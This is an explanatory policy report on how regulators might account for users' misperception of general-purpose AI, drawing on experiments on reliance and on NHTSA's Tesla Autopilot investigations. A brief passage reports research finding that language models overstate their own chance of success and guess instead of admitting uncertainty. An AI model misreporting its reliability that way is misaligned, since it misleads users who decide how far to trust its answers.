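# How regulators should account for user misperception in approving general-purpose AI

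## What misperception of AI is and when it causes harm

Misperception of AI capability is the difference between how often an AI system succeeds at a task and how often its user believes it succeeds. It can lead people to give a system tasks it does badly because they overrate it, or to withhold tasks it would do well because they underrate it. Regulators faced versions of this problem before chatbots existed, with partially automated cars and over-the-counter medicines. The question for AI policy is whether the rules for releasing a system should account for what users believe about it, or whether testing the system itself is enough.

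The question is hardest for general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such systems as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can therefore perform many tasks rather than one specialised function. Chatbots are a familiar example, and people use them for purposes their makers never listed.

### Capability, belief and reliance

Actual capability means how often a system succeeds on a given task under given conditions, and it can vary a good deal with those conditions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had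 to answer correctly on four tries at each of the four variants, sixteen in all. Neither figure is a success rate for easy questions in general, because the test kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. The higher figure is relevant to someone who asks once, while a firm that runs the same step all day without a human check needs something closer to the lower one.

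Perceived capability is how often a particular user thinks the system succeeds at a given task. Misperception is therefore specific to a task and a user. The same person may overrate a chatbot on legal citations and underrate it on translation, and a general statement that the public overestimates AI identifies neither error.

People's beliefs about an AI system also don't always match how they use it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish trust, which is a state of mind, from reliance, which is behavior, and note that a wish to save time or reduce workload also affects reliance. Over-reliance means using a system, or acting on its output, when the user would do better not to. Under-reliance means declining to use it when it would help. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) takes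 this distinction from a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who called the two errors "misuse" and "disuse". Their "misuse" does not imply malice, though in AI safety the word usually means deliberate harm.

Laboratory studies tend to use a narrower measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of this research, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. This makes each answer easy to score, but it counts accepting an occasional bad answer from an excellent system as over-reliance, even if the user was right to adopt the system. Raw counts can also mislead. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the incorrect advice, so they could tell good advice from bad, though not well. But they rejected correct advice in 20.8%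 of all trials and incorrect advice in only 9.7%, which could look like heavy under-reliance because the advice was correct three times out of four and there was far more correct advice to reject.

People can also rely on AI too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, participants missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. A regulator who assumed that people only ever trust AI too much would misjudge this group.

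Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, credits the concept to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and says it can be measured by counting the cases in which a person abandons a right answer for the machine's wrong one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a data-labelling task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if they had favourable attitudes toward AI or if correcting it took extra effort. The effect of attitudes fits an explanation based on mistaken beliefs, but the effect of effort fits it less well, because a person can know that a machine makes mistakes and still not check its output.

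### Why general-purpose AI makes the problem harder

A regulator can test how well a blood-pressure monitor does its one job and require the maker to print the result on the box. A regulator cannot do the same for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* that nobody can list all the models' tasks in advance, and that many ordinary ones, such as answering a firm's email, have no standard test.

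Users of general-purpose AI choose which tasks to give it. They watch a model handle a few questions and infer where else it will succeed. Vafa et al. show that these inferences can lead a more capable model to make more mistakes in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which would be odd for a person but is possible for a machine. The first model's user gives it only arithmetic. The second model's user may conclude that it can do all of mathematics and also give it single-variable problems, which it gets wrong.

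The paper expresses performance in use as the sum, over all questions *x*, of *h(x)* × *t(x)*. The term *t(x)* is 1 if the model answers *x* correctly and 0 otherwise, and *h(x)* is the share of the user's questions that are *x*. An ordinary benchmark fixes *h* in advance, but with a general-purpose system *h* depends on the model, because the model's behaviour affects what people choose to ask it.

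The calculus example is hypothetical, but some real models have equally strange ability profiles. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports results from July 2026 on 85 visual problems, including counting tangled loops and separate regions. Three human participants averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, a strong performer in reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%. Newer models have appeared since, and individual scores go out of date quickly, but users still can't tell from a model's excellent code that it may fail at counting loops. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) found that people judge AI by what is hard for humans, which makes such failures even harder to anticipate.

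Researchers call this unevenness "jagged" capability. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats it as an information problem, in which users see a system's average quality but need to know its reliability on the task in front of them. Gans illustrates the difference with a bridge that alternates between safe 2-metre spans and sagging 8-metre ones. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Someone who can tolerate 6 metres would wrongly decide to cross based on the published average. If the same person could see which spans were short, part of the bridge would become useful without any repair. The model is theoretical and Gans measures no actual product, but it gives a reason to doubt that one accurate percentage on a label would tell users what they need to know.

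Asking a system what it can do is no substitute for a label either. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their own success and found all of them overconfident, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute part of the problem to how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so models score higher by guessing when they are uncertain.

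### What rules can address, and at what stage

A rule can address what the system can do (a minimum score on a safety test), what users believe about it (a ban on exaggerated advertising), or what users do with it (a requirement for a camera that checks whether a driver is watching the road). The camera can prevent a crash even if the driver still thinks the car needs no supervision.

Changing one of these does not reliably change the next. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) sets out a model in which a person earns a reward for a correct decision, pays a penalty for a wrong one, and spends effort on any problem they solve alone. Such a person accepts the AI's answer whenever

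AI's chance of being right > own chance of being right − effort ÷ (reward + penalty).

The last term lowers how accurate a machine must be before a person defers to it. Because thinking takes effort, even a person with perfectly accurate beliefs will sometimes defer to a machine that is less accurate than they are. That may be sensible from the person's own point of view, but it is less so for a patient or client who is harmed by the mistake.

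Rules also differ in when they apply. *Certified Safe* (2024) explains that under approval before sale, a firm may not market a product until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. American drug law took this form after a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Its manufacturer had tested it for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. Congress began requiring evidence of safety in 1938 and trials of effectiveness in 1962.

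The United States uses a different system for cars, self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its own product meets the standards. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, cites the statute that places this duty on manufacturers (NHTSA, 2020). When a builder of tow-truck bodies wrote in November 1971 about a missing record of approval, NHTSA replied that it "does not 'approve' vehicles."

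Enforcement after sale covers some of what self-certification misses. NHTSA can order or encourage a recall of products that violate its standards, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also acts after the fact, but it polices advertising. It treats an advertisement as deceptive if it contains a claim or an omission that is likely to mislead consumers. Because this standard concerns what consumers are led to believe, an advertisement can break the law even if the product works exactly as designed.

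### When a gap between belief and truth does harm

Suppose a user gains *b* from a correct answer and loses *c* from a wrong one, and neither gains nor loses by leaving the system alone. If the system is right with probability *p*, relying on it is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. That is positive only when

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer devised the rule for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. With *b* for *B* and *c* for *H*, the two expressions are equal. Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule for grading language models. If a mistake loses 9 points and a correct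 answer earns 1, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident.

With those stakes, *b* = 1 and *c* = 9, the threshold is 0.90, and each task where someone relies on the system is worth 10*p* − 9. The accuracy figures below are fictional. The user in each row relies on the system only if they believe it is more than 90% accurate.

| Actual accuracy | Believed accuracy | Gap | User's choice | Cost of the misperception, per task |
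|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 95% | 7 points too high | Relies | Expected loss of 0.20 |
| 80% | 80% | None | Declines | None |
| 95% | 85% | 10 points too low | Declines | Forgoes a gain of 0.50 |
| 95% | 99% | 4 points too high | Relies | None |
| 60% | 85% | 25 points too high | Declines | None |
| 89% | 91% | 2 points too high | Relies | Expected loss of 0.10 |

A gap between believed and true accuracy does harm when the two fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The loss then depends on how far the true accuracy is from the threshold, not on how far the belief is from the truth. The largest gap in the table, 25 points, does no harm, while a gap of 2 points does. The 80% system is less accurate than the 88% one but does no harm, because people know how accurate it is and don't use it.

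The threshold depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer loses the user only 1, as it might for someone who wants ideas for a birthday toast, the threshold falls to 0.50. The system in the first row, which is 88% accurate but believed to be 95% accurate, then yields a gain of 0.76 per task, and the user's overestimate is harmless. A survey that finds people overrating a chatbot by 7 points therefore cannot show whether anyone is worse off unless we also know what they use it for.

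The model does not specify which error is worse, but many people who work on health have a view. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), which concerns community health workers in India, treats over-reliance as the more serious failure because a worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training and supervisors, while one who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. This argument is persuasive where the fallback is good, but weaker for a user with no supervisor to call and no clinic nearby. In the table, the largest single harm comes from under-reliance.

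The model also doesn't predict behaviour especially well. Djulbegovic and colleagues acknowledge that its thresholds have often looked implausibly far from the ones doctors use in practice. The model implies that people should become more cautious as errors become more serious. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes deferred to wrong AI advice more often, although the difference was not statistically significant. The threshold is best understood as a way to work out when a mistaken belief is harmful, while experiments are needed to find out what people do.

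### Harms that do not depend on what the user believes

Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations, not knowing that a language model had made them up. The lawyers would probably have checked the citations if they had known how often the model invented them, so a mistaken belief about the model helped cause the harm.

Someone who uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of a real person without consent is not mistaken about the tool. Better information about its capabilities would not protect the victim and might help the offender. The same is true of a fraudster who knows precisely how convincing a model's messages are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses nonconsensual sexual imagery as an example of harm to third parties, which developers may have too little incentive to prevent.

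To decide whether misperception caused a harm, regulators can ask whether the harm would have happened if the user had known exactly how often the system succeeds at the task. They should not go by who was hurt, because a user's misperception can also harm other people. For example, a driver who overrates a car's automated steering may injure a pedestrian who has never heard of the system.

Some cases are hard to classify with this test. A person may become emotionally dependent on a companion chatbot while understanding that it is software. An office worker who knows a tool's error rate may still accept its output unchecked when tired. The available incident counts do not separate such cases from misperception. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to sort 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found that cases of over-reliance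 had increased as AI spread. But their definition covers anyone who relied on a system without adequate checking, whatever that person believed about it.

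## Experiments on what people expect language models to do

Incident reports rarely record what a user believed before something went wrong, but experimenters can ask people to estimate how likely a model is to succeed at a task. They then compare the estimates with the model's results. These studies find that people both overestimate and underestimate models, and sometimes the same person does both on the same day. Most of the studies used models that developers have since replaced, so some of the findings may no longer hold.

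### Generalising from a few answers

Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalization function" for the way users extrapolate from a few answers. The function takes one question and the model's answer to it, and returns a person's belief that the same model will answer another question correctly.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online recruitment platform. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey used 79 tasks from two standard benchmarks, on subjects ranging from law to arithmetic, and collected 18,972 before-and-after judgements.

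For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers increasingly selected pairs that seemed likely to change it. The changes were fairly predictable. BERT, a small language model from 2018, could rank a pair that changed beliefs above one that did not 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method based only on whether the first answer was right. Wrong answers also seemed more likely than right ones to change beliefs. BERT's predicted chance of a change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

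These inferences are often wrong. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly tracked football players as they swapped positions, and people who saw this became more confident that it would solve another problem of the same kind. It got the second problem wrong, although the two were worded almost identically.

The calculus example was hypothetical, so Vafa and colleagues also tested whether more capable real models do worse in use when mistakes have serious consequences. They scored eight models on how well people's expectations would match the models' answers, and gave mistakes more weight for users who need more certainty before they rely on a model. GPT-4 scored highest for a user who relies on a model above 50% confidence (0.569) and for one who requires 90% (0.408). It came last only for a user who requires 99%, with 0.379 against 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model.

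That is a small difference, and the beliefs behind it are BERT's predictions, since nobody surveyed people about these eight models. At the 99% level, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt, on average, that a model will correctly answer the questions it gets wrong, and very little on how many such questions there are. The result therefore suggests that people would be no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than Alpaca's, but not that GPT-4 would do them more harm overall, since it makes fewer mistakes. Vafa and colleagues also prove that if neither model is perfect or useless, there is always some pattern of use under which the weaker one performs better. The proof does not show how often people use models that way.

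### Judging AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people judge AI as they tend to judge each other, by assuming a single underlying ability. Someone who solves a hard maths problem can presumably solve an easy one, and someone who fails an easy one will probably fail a hard one. When people apply this reasoning to AI, they rate a task's difficulty by how hard it is for humans.

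To test this, the researchers took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and defined a problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 in August 2023, answered 82% correctly, and its success rate hardly varied with difficulty. The researchers then asked 911 people to estimate ChatGPT's chance of solving each of ten problems, and paid them for accuracy.

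On average, people put the chance that ChatGPT would get a maths problem right at 80%, which is almost exactly correct. But their estimates were around 90% for the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. They overrated ChatGPT on easy problems, which encourages over-reliance, and underrated it on hard ones, which encourages under-reliance. Surveying people only about how often ChatGPT gets maths right would have revealed almost no misperception.

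The pattern persisted after people saw ChatGPT's results on another problem. After a success, people raised their estimates by about 1.6 points more for every 10 points of extra difficulty in the problem they had seen. After a failure, they lowered their estimates by about 0.8 points less for every 10 points of extra difficulty. Both responses make sense when judging a human test-taker, but they were mistakes for this model because a failure on an easy problem was no more informative about its general ability than a failure on a hard one.

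A second experiment examined how people act on such beliefs. Participants could assign problems to a person or to an AI that was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems. People were right on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, so the best strategy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. After 60 practice rounds with feedback, participants assigned ten more problems of each kind.

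Half of the participants dealt with an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers. The others saw the same system described as a "black box". With Morgan, 34% gave the AI both sets of problems, compared with 15% for the black box. Fewer participants chose the best policy with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

These figures come from only 117 people. An earlier sample of 309 also showed less over-adoption with the black box, but participants did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which set was harder for people, so the researchers labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" in the second round. The effect on over-adoption is better supported than the improvement in decisions because it appeared in both samples.

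The researchers chose the success rates to make over-adoption likely, but it was the less harmful error. Giving the AI the easy problems led to about 1.2 fewer correct answers in ten, while keeping it away from the hard ones would have led to 4.3 fewer.

Under-reliance was the main concern in their field experiment, which used Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and child-rearing. Dewey sometimes answers the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice about where to install the seat and advice about baby food are both useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

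Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real errors made by Dewey, a parenting chatbot. One group saw errors that looked reasonable, and the other saw errors that other parents had rated as equally useless but less reasonable. Beliefs about Dewey's performance fell 80% further in the second group. When offered a link to the chatbot or links to parenting articles, 39% of the second group chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the first. Only 1.3% of the second group (about 6 people) went on to use it, compared with 3.3% of the first (about 15), so the evidence on behaviour outside the experiment is thin. Parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so many of those who turned away were probably giving up a good source of advice.

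Raux suggested in an interview (Zaino, 2025, *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*) that developers might train models to avoid the mistakes that damage trust most, instead of simply maximising the share of good answers. That would help users who are too pessimistic, but it would also make a poor system look better than it is, because its remaining errors would be the ones people forgive most easily.

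### Expecting a chatbot to choose as its user would

Many decisions, such as how much to give to charity or how much risk to take with savings, have no correct answer and depend on what a person wants. Someone who leaves such a decision to an AI system needs to know what it will choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) tested whether people know what AI systems will choose. "Alignment" here means the match between the AI's choices and the user's preferences.

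In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine decisions with small amounts of real money at stake. They then predicted what a chatbot, GPT-4o, would choose on average if it made the same decisions for a busy human user. Participants saw the chatbot's exact instructions and earned a bonus for predictions within 10% of its actual average. The averages for four of the decisions were as follows.

| Decision | People's own choice | Their prediction for the chatbot | GPT-4o's choice |
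|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In eight of the nine decisions, the average prediction was only 8 to 20% of the way from the human choice to GPT-4o's choice. In the ninth, the bet in the table, people expected GPT-4o to take slightly more risk than they did, but it took much less.

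Participants' predictions also correlated with their own choices. A participant who gave away 10 tokens more than another typically predicted that the chatbot would give about 3.5 more. Across the nine decisions, this figure ranged from 1.5 to 4.9 for every 10 points of difference. He and colleagues call this self-projection. Participants' generosity also predicted what they expected in a new giving problem they had not faced themselves, so they were not simply repeating their earlier answers.

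In a follow-up, 300 new participants predicted other people's choices instead. They projected their own choices about as strongly, but their predictions were much more accurate on average. As with the maths problems, the earlier participants seem to have predicted language models' behaviour with a method that works reasonably well for humans but does not fit the models.

This kind of misperception leads mainly to over-reliance. Someone who thinks a chatbot shares their attitude to risk has less reason to check what it does with their money. However, the experiment measured what people predicted the chatbot would choose, not whether they would let it choose for them. GPT-4o also had no information about the user and had to answer immediately, without working through the problem. A system with access to its user's history might choose more as the user would. He and colleagues expect self-projection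 to persist despite such improvements, because people with different preferences make different predictions about the same chatbot, and they cannot all be right.

### Confidence in a particular answer

People also judge a model's answers after reading them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared users' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, the probability it assigns internally to the answer it gives. They call this difference the calibration gap. They also measured the discrimination gap, the difference in how well people and the model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

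Suppose a model is 95% confident in one answer and 55% confident in another, and a reader who finds both explanations equally fluent gives each an 85% chance of being right. The reader is 10 points too confident on average, which is a calibration gap. There is also a discrimination gap, because the reader can't tell which answer to check even though the model's confidence levels would help.

UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers's university, reports that people in the experiments generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both findings suggest that users are likely to rely on chatbots too much. The second also gives developers an incentive to make answers longer without making them more accurate, because a chatbot that writes more will seem more reliable.

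Steyvers and colleagues then reworded the explanations to express doubt when the model's internal confidence was low and certainty when it was high, which narrowed both gaps. Unlike a warning label or a published accuracy figure, this wording varies from one answer to the next, so it can help users decide which answers to check. But the wording is only as accurate as the model's confidence. Barkan and colleagues found that models overestimate their own chances of success, so a user who adopted such a model's confidence exactly would overestimate them too.

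### How misjudging a better model can reduce output

A language model can speed up work, provided people know when to hand a task over to it, as Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) analyzes mathematically what happens when they don't. The paper reports no experiment, but it shows how a better model could make its users less productive.

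A worker has *C* hours to spend on projects. Each project takes *t₀* hours to set up. The AI then attempts it and succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−*αs*), where *s* is the AI's scale, measured on a logarithmic scale of model size or computing power, and *α* is how much scale helps with this kind of work. The worker spends *t* hours checking the result. If the AI has failed, checking fixes the problem with probability 1 − e^(−*t*). The expected number of successful projects is

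(1 − e^(−*αs* − *t*)) × *C* / (*t* + *t₀*).

More checking makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker knows *s*, because model versions and prices are public, but has to guess *α*. They know they have a bigger model, but not how much better it is at their job.

If the worker guesses *α* correctly or underrates it, output never falls as the AI improves, though it grows more slowly when the worker underrates *α*. If the worker overrates *α* by enough, output can fall as the AI improves, even below what the worker would achieve with no AI.

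The table below applies the equations to an invented case with 100 hours of work and one hour of setup per project. One worker knows the true *α*, one believes it is three times as high, and one believes it is a third as high.

| AI's actual success rate | Rate the overrating worker believes | Successes, accurate worker | Successes, overrating worker | Successes, underrating worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
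| 0% (no AI) | 0% | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 10% | 27% | 33 | 32 | 33 |
| 20% | 49% | 36 | 23 | 35 |
| 30% | 66% | 38 | 30 | 37 |
| 50% | 88% | 50 | 50 | 43 |
| 80% | 99% | 80 | 80 | 66 |

When the AI succeeds 20% of the time, a worker who rates it accurately checks each project for about 49 minutes, while one who overrates it checks for about three. The overrating worker gets through 96 projects instead of 55, but only 24% of them succeed instead of 64%.

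Overrating a weak AI does more harm than underrating it, but this reverses as the AI improves. Once the AI succeeds half the time, even the worker in this example who judges it accurately stops checking, so overrating it does no further damage, while the worker who underrates it wastes hours on unnecessary review. This generously assumes that a failed project wastes only the time spent on it. Where an unchecked mistake can injure a patient or lose a court case, checking would remain worthwhile for much better systems, and overrating them would remain dangerous.

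Qi and Wang also show that employers and workers may want different beliefs about the AI. The employer pays for the AI on every project and the worker does not, so the employer prefers fewer projects and more careful checking. Workers who slightly underrate the AI will check more, which can raise profits, and correcting their view can lower profits. Employers therefore have a clear reason to correct overconfidence, but not always mild scepticism.

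He and colleagues find a similar paradox for delegated decisions. In their model, a person may sensibly refuse to let a badly matched AI choose for them. If the match improves a little, someone who overestimates it may start to delegate too early and end up worse off than before.

### Whether experience or better models correct the errors

The available evidence gives only limited support to the idea that these mistakes disappear as people get used to AI. In the adoption experiment, 45% of the participants who worked with Morgan still did not make the best choice after 60 rounds of feedback. He and colleagues found that people who used generative AI at least two days a week projected their own preferences about as much as others did, and predicted GPT-4o's choices no more accurately. Paying subscribers did no better. These comparisons rely on what different people reported about themselves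 at one point in time, so they cannot show how using a chatbot for a year affects one person.

Experience can also leave people with a false impression of how much time AI saves. Qi and Wang cite a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer with the tools, but still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time. AI coding tools have improved a great deal since that 2025 trial, so the slowdown may no longer occur, but the developers' failure to notice it is harder to dismiss. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks, which in its preregistered studies included naming one Olympic medallist and giving another word for "enjoy". A person who uses a chatbot for these tasks may lose time, which counts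 as over-reliance even if the answer is correct.

Feedback might not be enough because, as Qi and Wang point out, users often learn whether the AI was right only when they follow its advice. A doctor who overrules a correct recommendation may never find out that it was correct. Performance also varies between tasks, and a new model may arrive before users have learned the limits of the old one. Dreyfuss and Raux's theory implies that pessimism about AI can last indefinitely, because a person who never uses it sees nothing that would change their mind. It also predicts that people who fully equate what is hard for humans with what is hard for AI will end up using AI for everything or for nothing. Most participants in the experiment divided the work sensibly, so real users seem to make this mistake only partly.

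Better models do not automatically remove misperception either. When He and colleagues compared participants' predictions with the choices of four models, the predictions matched the smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, better than the larger ones. Vafa and colleagues found that expectations matched GPT-4 best at the 50% level, but this is partly because optimistic guesses are more often correct when a model is usually right.

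Improvements in models can also reverse the direction of the error. A current model would probably answer nearly all of Dreyfuss and Raux's school maths problems correctly. If people still believed what they did in 2023, when they estimated that AI would correctly answer 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, they would now underrate it throughout the test, especially on the hard problems. The same people might still overrate it on tasks that look trivial, such as counting tangled loops, which leading models were failing in July 2026. A regulator who measured users' beliefs about one model could therefore be wrong about whether they overrate or underrate its successor.

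## Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving in the United States

American regulators and courts have had to work out what drivers expect of Tesla's cars mainly from crash records, advertisements and expert testimony, whereas researchers can ask people what they expect of a chatbot. The two products at issue, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, are Level 2 systems, meaning that they steer and control speed while a person supervises at all times. Autopilot combines a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving is a more ambitious package that Tesla has sold since 2016.

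### How NHTSA came to treat expectations as part of a defect

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the report that closed the agency's first Autopilot inquiry, the trailer should have been visible for at least seven seconds, but the driver neither braked nor steered. The driver's last recorded action was to set the cruise control to 74 miles per hour, less than two minutes before the impact.

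NHTSA found no defect, because the car had done what Tesla designed it to do. Manufacturers had developed the automatic emergency brakes of that period to prevent rear-end collisions, and none of the companies NHTSA contacted said theirs would brake for a vehicle crossing the road. Tesla had also told drivers about Autopilot's limits in the owner's manual, software update notes, an agreement they accepted before first using Autosteer, and a message shown each time they switched it on. If the car did not detect the driver's hands on the wheel, it displayed a warning, then sounded two increasingly insistent chimes, and finally slowed down. A September 2016 update also disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive if the driver ignored the alerts.

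Some facts in the same report could have supported a different conclusion. The manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let them turn it on anywhere. In a footnote, NHTSA acknowledged that other jurisdictions had raised concerns about the name "Autopilot" but said the issue was outside the scope of its inquiry.

NHTSA opened a second inquiry in August 2021. *NHTSA Opens Investigation into Tesla Crashes Involving Autopilot*, a summary by the law firm Babst Calland, says the agency cited 11 crashes involving emergency vehicles, which had injured 17 people and killed one. In the earliest crash, in 2018, a Model S hit the back of a fire engine parked on a California freeway. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal body that investigates accidents, had already found that this driver relied too heavily on Autopilot.

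In June 2022 NHTSA expanded the inquiry, by then called EA22002, to examine whether Autopilot weakened drivers' supervision. In 2017 the agency had mainly asked whether the technology worked as designed. Under the new approach, a car that worked as designed could still be defective if the design encouraged people to stop watching the road.

The agency closed EA22002 in April 2024. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and concludes that this gap "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes."

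### What the crashes show about drivers

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes reported up to the end of August 2023. It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the investigation. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Another 145 involved a loss of control on a slippery road, and in 111 the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident. All 14 deaths in these three groups occurred in the frontal crashes.

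NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that investigators studied 143 of the frontal crashes closely. Of those, 109 had enough data to measure how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
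| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. A car travelling at 70 miles per hour covers more than 150 metres in that time. NHTSA also examined vehicle data from 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and in 78%, the driver steered that late or not at all. In July 2023, in Warrenton, Virginia, a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path, in a fatal crash that closely resembled the one in 2016.

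This is strong evidence that the drivers weren't paying attention, but weaker evidence of what they believed. One driver might be sure that Autopilot will stop for a truck, while another knows it might not but looks at a phone anyway. If neither brakes, the record shows the same lack of braking, though only the first would have acted differently had they known what the system could do. NHTSA's summary mentions "drivers' expectations" but doesn't report any interviews or surveys that measured them.

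The drivers had also satisfied Tesla's monitoring system, which at that time checked for engagement mainly by sensing small forces on the steering wheel. A person can rest a hand on the wheel while looking elsewhere, so the system did not detect whether drivers were watching the road. NHTSA could therefore find a safety problem without proving what the drivers believed.

The crash counts do not measure how dangerous Autopilot was per mile. Tesla's cars usually reported a crash automatically only if it set off an airbag or similar device, and NHTSA estimates that airbags deploy in just 18% of crashes reported to police. Most rival makers relied on customers to report crashes, so comparing totals could have made Tesla look worse merely because it knew about more of its crashes. NHTSA says it accounted for this by examining the circumstances of each crash, such as how long the hazard was visible,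 instead of relying on raw counts.

### The comparison with other makers and the recall

The comparison with rival systems suggests why Tesla's drivers might have stopped paying attention. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a system that did much of the driving with weak checks on the driver. It concluded that drivers were more confident in Autopilot because it was easy to turn on and exercised more control over the car than its rivals did.

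Autopilot resisted when the driver tried to steer, and if the driver pushed harder, Autosteer switched off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed helping automatically. NHTSA thought Tesla's approach could discourage people from taking part in the driving.

Drivers could also be mistaken about whether the car was steering itself, which engineers call mode confusion. After a driver overrode Autosteer, the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed but stopped steering to stay in its lane. In the group of crashes NHTSA studied closely, 55 followed an apparently accidental override, 43 of them less than five seconds later. Mode confusion differs from overrating a system, since a driver who knew precisely how well Autosteer worked could still fail to notice that it was off. Giving that driver an accuracy figure would not help, but a clearer signal that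 Autosteer was off might.

NHTSA also returned to a question it had declined to consider in 2017, and concluded that the name "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control and may lead people to trust the system too much. Competitors generally used words such as "assist", "sense" or "team", which imply that the driver and the system share the work. The agency did not say how much the name contributed to any crash. Comparing Tesla with its rivals can't show this either, because their systems also differed in steering and monitoring.

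Tesla filed recall 23V838, covering 2,031,220 vehicles, in December 2023, after NHTSA presented its findings. Tesla acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse. A software update made warnings more prominent, added checks on whether drivers were paying attention, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed those checks. The changes were meant to affect drivers' behavior, and Tesla kept the Autopilot name.

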